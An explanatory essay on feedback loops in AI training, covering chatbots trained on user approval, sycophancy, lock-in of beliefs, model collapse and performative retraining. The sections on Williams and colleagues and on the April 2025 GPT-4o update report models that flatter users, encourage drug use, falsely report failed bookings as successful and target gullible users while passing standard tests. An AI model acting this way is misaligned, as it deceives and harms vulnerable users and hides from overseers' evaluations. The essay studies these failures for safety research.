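A platform could measure this by dividing its users into groups, giving each group its own recommender, and training each recommender only on that group's data for a year. If every recommender filled a few slots at random, the platform could see how each person's response to the same topic in the same position changed over time. It would also have to record who left. It should choose groups whose members rarely follow people in other groups, since a post that becomes popular in one group could otherwise spread to the rest.

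## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Recommenders infer what people want from clicks, but a chatbot's developer can ask users directly, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and train the chatbot to produce more of what they approve of. The chatbot can then score better by being useful or by changing what its users approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant could keep encouraging her, or it could soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to order fast food. Soothing her may earn more approval, and her satisfaction would be sincere.

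### Whose preferences count

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the world, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, moods and preferences. The AI's actions can change θ too, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. The AI influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

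In one of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone. Each day an AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which makes her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If she starts out tired, the totals over three days are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Nudge every day | Leave her alone |
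|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Those she has each day, before the trainer acts | 100 | 30 |
| Those she has at the end | 300 | 30 |

The trainer should leave her alone according to her earlier preferences, but nudge her according to her later ones. If each day is scored by her preferences on that day, nudging is better only over three days or more. Over two days, nudging scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving her alone scores 20.

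Many people would side with the energetic Diana. But Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who wants never to see conspiracy theories but would always want them once an AI had turned him into a believer. Bob's case has the same mathematical structure as Diana's, so no rule based only on the scores can allow the trainer but forbid the conspiracy feed.

Always using the earlier preferences would protect Bob, unless he was already a believer when the developers recorded them. In that case, the AI would work to keep him a believer, and asking him again later would only confirm the recorded preferences. A more cautious rule allows influence only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. For both Diana and Bob, the only policy that meets this rule is to do nothing.

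Carroll and colleagues think ordinary chatbot training comes closest to using a person's final preferences, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. By that standard, nudging Diana once scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 10, so even a system trained to look only one day ahead will nudge her. Short-sighted training, which kept the incentive hidden in Krueger's tests, therefore offers less protection here.

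### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A chatbot can also win approval without changing anyone, by exploiting preferences people already have. Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences increases it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well on it.)

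In the simplest case, all replies that agree with a user's false belief earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another. If people prefer the agreeing reply with probability *p*, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees by

[*p* / (1 − *p*)]^β

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before training, and people prefer agreement only 55 percent of the time. With β = 1, the chatbot's rate of agreement rises to 23 percent. With β = 5 it is 41 percent, and with β = 10 it is 65 percent. People's preferences stay the same throughout.

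Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by a penalty just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. In this example the penalty would be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The developers would also need a way to recognise false beliefs, because applying the same penalty to true ones would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

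The evidence is less clear on whether people prefer to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, while the less agreeable reply led by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose creators recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

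Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right in general, but Shapira's formula shows why a small average preference is only partly reassuring. The difference between datasets also matters for anyone collecting thumbs-up ratings, since people voting on a public website probably resemble a chatbot's ordinary users more than recruited annotators do.

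### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when some users reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected the next batch with the updated version.

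The simulated conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. In the second, they wanted agreement with their politics. In the third, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the fourth, they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise the ratings they gave later.

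Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also made users more likely to make harmful choices by leaving out the drawbacks. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Most people who confide in a chatbot probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the first kind of conversation with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could target these users even if they weren't described as gullible,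 but only if something in the conversation distinguished them from the others.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

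In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline replies that got through.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. They showed none when 2 percent of users were gameable, as one would expect if the chatbot misbehaves only with people like those users. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not reduce the harmful encouragement. A developer would do better to inspect conversations like those used in training, although GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtler behaviour in those conversations too.

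These experiments cover only part of what Carroll's framework describes. In the conversations about habits and politics, the chatbot learned which replies already pleased its users. In the booking conversations, it gave users a false belief, and in the advice conversations, it changed what users did and so how they later rated it. But conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and no user returned in a later round with different tastes. In trials with up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful.

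No real people took part either. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead real evaluators about whether its answers are correct. This finding makes the booking result more believable, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

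OpenAI has described a case in which it used real users' approval in training a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

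OpenAI's usual evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

The user trial was a poor check for this mistake because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly measured the same approval that the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please people rather than give good advice would be expected to do well in the trial. The testers' unease was more useful because they compared the replies with OpenAI's standards for the model.

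By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The episode shows that a company can reward approval, get a more sycophantic model and miss the sycophancy in testing. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal by itself, because OpenAI changed several things together and reported no test that removed only that signal. It also doesn't document the longer loop, in which flattery changes what users approve of and their new ratings train the next model. The full release lasted only a few days, and OpenAI reported no evidence of either step.

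### Approval and retraining in products

A longer loop would need many rounds of release and retraining, and some products already go through them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public and used conversations with released versions to help train later ones. In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight increased engagement, by as much as 19.4 percent on one measure.

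Meta based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences because users' own reactions were noisy. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict how often users would react to a reply with "Love". Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. Used alone, however, the model would have put too much weight on a positive tone, so even accurate predictions of approval are not necessarily a good measure of help.

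The week-long trials show that a new version gets a different response from similar users, but they can't show whether months with the earlier versions had changed those users. Meta could test this by leaving a random group on an old version for several months, then asking that group and users who received the updates to rate the same replies. If their ratings differed, the chatbot would have changed the people who supply its training data.

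Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence of what users' ratings would reward. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or make their value judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand posed a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

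Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could explain the increase, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or growing trust in AI in general, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

*Tailored to you* (2026) gives more direct evidence that using a chatbot changes people's behaviour. In its experiment, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some had a version personalised using past conversations or a survey, and others had a standard one. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whichever version they had, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study doesn't show that these changes would alter the ratings a developer trains on.

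### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the loop between chatbots and users will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs. In the proposed loop, models learn what people believe, repeat it to them with added authority, and then learn from people who have become more confident in it.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and *n* users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each user makes a new, imperfect observation and hears the chatbot's estimate, and the chatbot learns the users' estimates. Each side discounts the other's confidence, the chatbot by a factor λ₁ and the users by a factor λ₂. But in a form of self-delusion spread over a population, both sides count old evidence again because neither allows for its own earlier opinions being part of what it hears.

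A round trip from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

*n* λ₁ λ₂

If this is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, and everyone becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens if both factors are slightly above 0.1.

The threshold is easy to pass because the chatbot adds up all its users' confidence. If it averaged that confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/*n* and lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, so users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. A "false" value in the theorem may also be very close to the truth, because the early observations that dominate the final belief come from many people. With 100 users, equal discounts on both sides, independent errors and a round-trip factor of 1.1, the final error would typically be about 2 percent of the error in a single observation.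 An early mistake that everyone shared would do much more harm, because later evidence could not correct it.

Qiu's team also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model discussed four controversial topics with a central authority that summarised their views. The group moved towards one extreme on each topic. However, the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows little about how real people would respond.

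A harmful loop can arise without retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a single user who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot can still make this user confident of something false, even if the chatbot never invents facts or if the user knows it might be sycophantic. This result is also theoretical, and it concerns a user's beliefs within a conversation, not the data for the next model.

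Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a log of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. At each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards. They expected this pattern if newer models had learned from recent users and were narrowing what people talked about.

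The results are less consistent over the whole period. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. A separate analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users, which helps rule out a change in who was using the site as the explanation. All six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and neither used the researchers' preferred measure.

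Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Other events around the same dates could have contributed, and people may ask about a narrower range of topics without changing their beliefs. The comparison also can't distinguish a feedback loop from influence in one direction. A new version that was better at certain tasks could attract more messages about them even if its developers hadn't trained it on any recent user data.

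## Language models that write or select their own training data

A chatbot that influences its users affects its later training data through them. A language model can also affect that data directly, because developers collect text from the web, some of it written by earlier models, and often deliberately use models to generate training examples. The basic problem appears even when each data point is a single number.

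### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

Suppose a program fits a normal distribution to ten measurements drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then replaces the measurements with ten new numbers drawn from the fitted distribution, and repeats the process. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With *n* measurements, the average estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance, so with ten measurements the average variance falls by a tenth with each fit.

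| Generation | Average variance | Share of values more than 2 away from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.07% |

The last column assumes that the mean stays at 0 and the variance equals its average. Rare values disappear first, so by the tenth generation the variance has fallen by about two thirds, but values beyond 2 are more than sixty times rarer than they were at the start.

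Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* makes the variance estimate right on average, but it doesn't prevent the collapse, because the errors multiply from one generation to the next. If one generation overestimates the variance by half and another underestimates it by half, the variance ends up at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at 1. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually goes to zero with any fixed sample size.

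The mean also drifts. Under maximum likelihood, its squared movements add up on average to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1, the variance of a single original measurement. The program therefore ends up assigning all probability to one value, which is no better an estimate of the true mean than one measurement picked at random.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the spread takes roughly *n* generations to vanish when each generation learns from *n* samples, so it lasts much longer with larger samples. It also gives a formula for how long a word survives if each generation only copies word frequencies from a sample of the previous generation's text. Under this formula, a word that appears once in the original text has a 63 percent chance of surviving one generation and a 16 percent chance of surviving ten. A word that appears a hundred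 times has about an 86 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations.

### Model collapse in a language model

Shumailov's team called this process model collapse. In its early stage, a model loses the tails of the original distribution. In its late stage, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. The team names two causes besides sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. More data would not remove either cause.

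They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text, they had the model write the next 64, and they trained the next generation on the result. One version discarded all the original text, while in the other every generation also trained on a random 10 percent of it.

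Perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words a model is undecided between, was 115 on held-out original text before the extra training and 34 after training on the real text. Without any original text in their training data, later generations were 20 to 28 points worse, but still much better than the model before the extra training. With 10 percent of the original text, the loss was minor. The samples look worse than you would expect from these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

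Shumailov and colleagues concluded that training indiscriminately on generated text "causes irreversible defects in the resulting models". But they generated the text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search would have removed some rare text however well each model fitted its data. Repetitive output is an unlikely explanation for the defects, because performance got worse when they penalised repeats, but the text in that test still came from beam search.

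### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies had mostly replaced old data with new, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size by random sampling. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

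The error on held-out original stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This happened with all four models, which had between 9 million and 125 million parameters, and at both levels of sampling randomness.

The accumulating models had more data to train on, so the researchers also ran a version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. Keeping the original stories does. The result also doesn't depend on anything special about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

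The mathematics is simplest for a straight-line model that gets the same number of new examples in each generation. If the first model's average squared error is 1, later errors are:

| Generation | New data replace old | All data generated, but dataset grows | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

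Every batch of generated data contains fresh random noise. Under replacement, the next model takes on all of that noise, in addition to the errors it inherits, so each generation adds 1. Under accumulation, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool. Its noise moves the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This holds even though only one percent of the pool is original by generation 100.

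A limit on total error doesn't guarantee that the model keeps every rare feature. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they use different standards. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result is compatible with the table, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a stricter standard, that later models stay close to the first one. Its guarantee that they will do so requires exponentially less generated data than real data.

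### Counting generated data as evidence

Accumulation keeps the error small, but the table shows that the error never falls below 1. In this setting, generated data only make the model worse, because they add no information about the world to the original data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier result that an estimate from generated data has twice the variance of one from the real data.

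An analyst who doesn't know which data are generated will think they made an estimate more precise when they made it less precise. Suppose 100 real measurements give an estimate of a mean with an error variance of 0.01. The analyst fits a distribution to them, generates 100 more numbers and averages all 200. The error variance rises to 0.0125, but the usual formula for 200 independent measurements gives 0.005. A 95 percent confidence interval based on that formula contains the true mean in only 78 percent of repeated studies, and in only 38 percent after ten generations of accumulated data.

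The same error can happen with text. If a model invents a date and a thousand websites copy it, a later model may train on a thousand apparent confirmations of one guess. This resembles self-delusion within a conversation, except that the model's output comes back through its training data. To correct the error, developers need to know where text came from. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers started watermarking machine translations because they worried their translation model was training on its own output.

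### Adding new human text

Retained data can limit the noise, but only new information can correct an error in the original data. Hardt calculates how fast new human text corrects such an error, assuming each model has unlimited examples and fits its data perfectly. If a share λ of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new human text, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by λ. With 90 percent generated text, 35 percent of the initial error remains after ten rounds and 10 percent after 22. The human text is the stable signal, as the basic default rate was in the lender example.

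With no human text, λ is 1 and the model never changes. This is consistent with the collapse of the normal distribution, because that collapse came from finite samples, which Hardt's calculation leaves out. With unlimited samples, the model would never lose a rare word or correct an error.

Hardt also considers a pool from which nothing is removed. If a tenth of each round's additions are human, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to *t*^−0.1, where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Keeping everything therefore preserves old mistakes along with good original data. A developer who could identify the generated text would do better to keep the old human text and drop the old generated text.

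### When a loop amplifies a bias

Real models don't copy their data perfectly, and some of their errors are consistently in the same direction. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always gives the likelier label calls them all nurses and is right two thirds of the time, the best possible accuracy. If people use it to tag 80 percent of new photos and the rest are tagged correctly, 93 percent of the new tags will be "nurse", and anyone who trusts the tags will conclude that few of the women are doctors.

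A classifier that samples its labels, picking "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, would leave the proportion unchanged but label only 56 percent of the photos correctly.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the amplification. Suppose each model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, and each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. The model's total bias can then never exceed the original by more than

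δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

For example, suppose δ is two percentage points and the model labels 80 percent of new examples. If the data have drifted by eight points, the model adds δ and is off by ten. The 80 percent it labels have that ten-point error and the rest have none, so the new data are off by eight points on average and the drift stops.

In an experiment where models labelled activities in photos, the starting model already predicted women 90 percent of the time in categories where about 70 percent of the people were women. After 16 rounds with 80 percent model-labelled data, the figure rose to 97 percent.

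The language experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences for 13 rounds. With random sampling (restricted to fairly likely words), the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem would have allowed given the first model's estimated δ. This strengthens the suspicion that beam search contributed to the jackrabbits. Beam search can't explain collapse in general, because Gerstgrasser's models declined under random sampling too.

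### Choosing which generated examples to keep

Generated data can become informative if something outside the generator selects it. If a program writes a hundred solutions to a problem and keeps those that pass a reliable test, the kept solutions contain information from the test. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) finds that such selection can prevent collapse even when the selector makes mistakes. But a stronger model isn't always a better selector. Text written by Meta's Llama 2 gave better results when Llama 2 itself selected it than when the newer Llama 3 did.

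In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a small system that selects its own training examples. A router decides whether a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers a question in fast or slow mode. The fast mode answers directly, while the slow mode reasons first on maths problems and takes a vote among five answers on common-sense questions.

For each training question, the router makes five attempts, sampling the mode for each from its current probabilities. A correct answer scores 1, minus 0.1 for every thousand tokens used. The mode of the highest-scoring attempt becomes the question's label, and the router retrains on 10,000 questions to predict these labels. A label gets more weight when the two modes' best scores are further apart, and no weight if all five attempts used the same mode.

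A mode the router favours gets more attempts, so it has more chances to produce the best answer. If the modes were equally good and the router gave the slow one 80 percent of the attempts, the slow mode would produce the best answer 80 percent of the time. The router always gives each mode at least 10 percent of the attempts, so it keeps getting evidence about both.

### How an early error reaches later data

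An ideal version of this router would retrain on unlimited questions. After the first round, the real router differs slightly from the ideal one because its sample was finite. It then collects its second batch using slightly wrong probabilities, so the labels differ too. Its next error is a new sampling error plus *b* times the old error, where *b* is how much the next fit changes per unit change in the current model. For the lender, *b* was 0.4.

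The variances add up in the same way. If V is the variance of the estimate after round *t* and S is the variance from one round's sampling,

V(*t* + 1) = *b*² V(*t*) + S

An ordinary confidence interval uses only S, as if the latest dataset came from an outside source. With *b* = 0.4, V settles at S/(1 − 0.16), or 1.19 S, and an ordinary 95 percent interval covers the ideal value about 93 percent of the time. With *b* = 0.57, coverage falls to about 89 percent. For a model with several parameters, *b* is a matrix.

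To correct the interval, Gao and colleagues estimate *b* and carry the variance forward from round to round. They can calculate the router's effect on its data because they know the probability that it chooses each mode. When the effect is unknown, they deploy slightly altered models and compare the resulting data, as a bank could deliberately vary its prices. The resulting interval is for the ideal model in the same round. To cover the performatively stable model, they widen the interval by an upper bound on the distance between the ideal model and the stable one. This bound shrinks with every round.

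### Coverage for the router

Gao's team simulated 10,000 runs of the router and of a lending market with strong feedback, in which high interest rates drive away the safer borrowers. The table gives the share of runs in which a nominal 95 percent interval contained the stable model. For the router, the interval is a five-dimensional region.

| How they built the interval | Router | Lending market |
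|---|---|---|
| One fit, no retraining | 84.86% | 4.43% |
| Retraining, inherited error ignored | 98.60% | 92.11% |
| Retraining, inherited error included | 98.61% | 96.60% |

The interval from a single fit is valid for the model that unlimited data from the first round would produce. For the router, it contained that model in 95.25 percent of runs. But that model isn't stable, because using it changes the data.

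Including inherited error made almost no difference for the router, because its *b* was only about 0.07, which raises the variance by less than half a percent. The router's coverage is above 95 percent because the widening is deliberately cautious. In the lending market, where *b* was about 0.57, ordinary intervals contained the ideal model for the same round in 88.77 percent of runs, close to the formula's prediction, and corrected intervals contained it in 94.67 percent.

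The correction needs a lot of data when the feedback is unknown. In every round of the lending simulation, the researchers fitted the model to 10,000 observations but used 200,000 more for the correction, half from the current model and half from a slightly altered one. They also gave the estimator a formula that included the correct answer. A real lender would not have the extra borrowers or the right formula. With a general-purpose formula, coverage of the ideal model fell to 93.22 percent.

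### Precise knowledge of a poor router

Even a narrow, correct interval shows only where retraining leads, not whether the resulting router performs well. The stable router sends 56 percent of maths problems to the slow mode, although that mode scores 0.71 on them on average and the fast mode scores 0.11. Sending every question in both datasets to the slow mode would raise the overall score from 0.50 to 0.63. The router stays near an even split because the researchers trained it with a strong penalty on large parameters, which also helps guarantee that it converges.

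The language model's answers came from a fixed collection. The setting was also favourable because the researchers scored every attempt against a reference answer, so each round brought in evidence the router had not produced. If a model graded its own answers instead, an error in its grading could recur in every round. Adding questions would narrow the interval without correcting that error.
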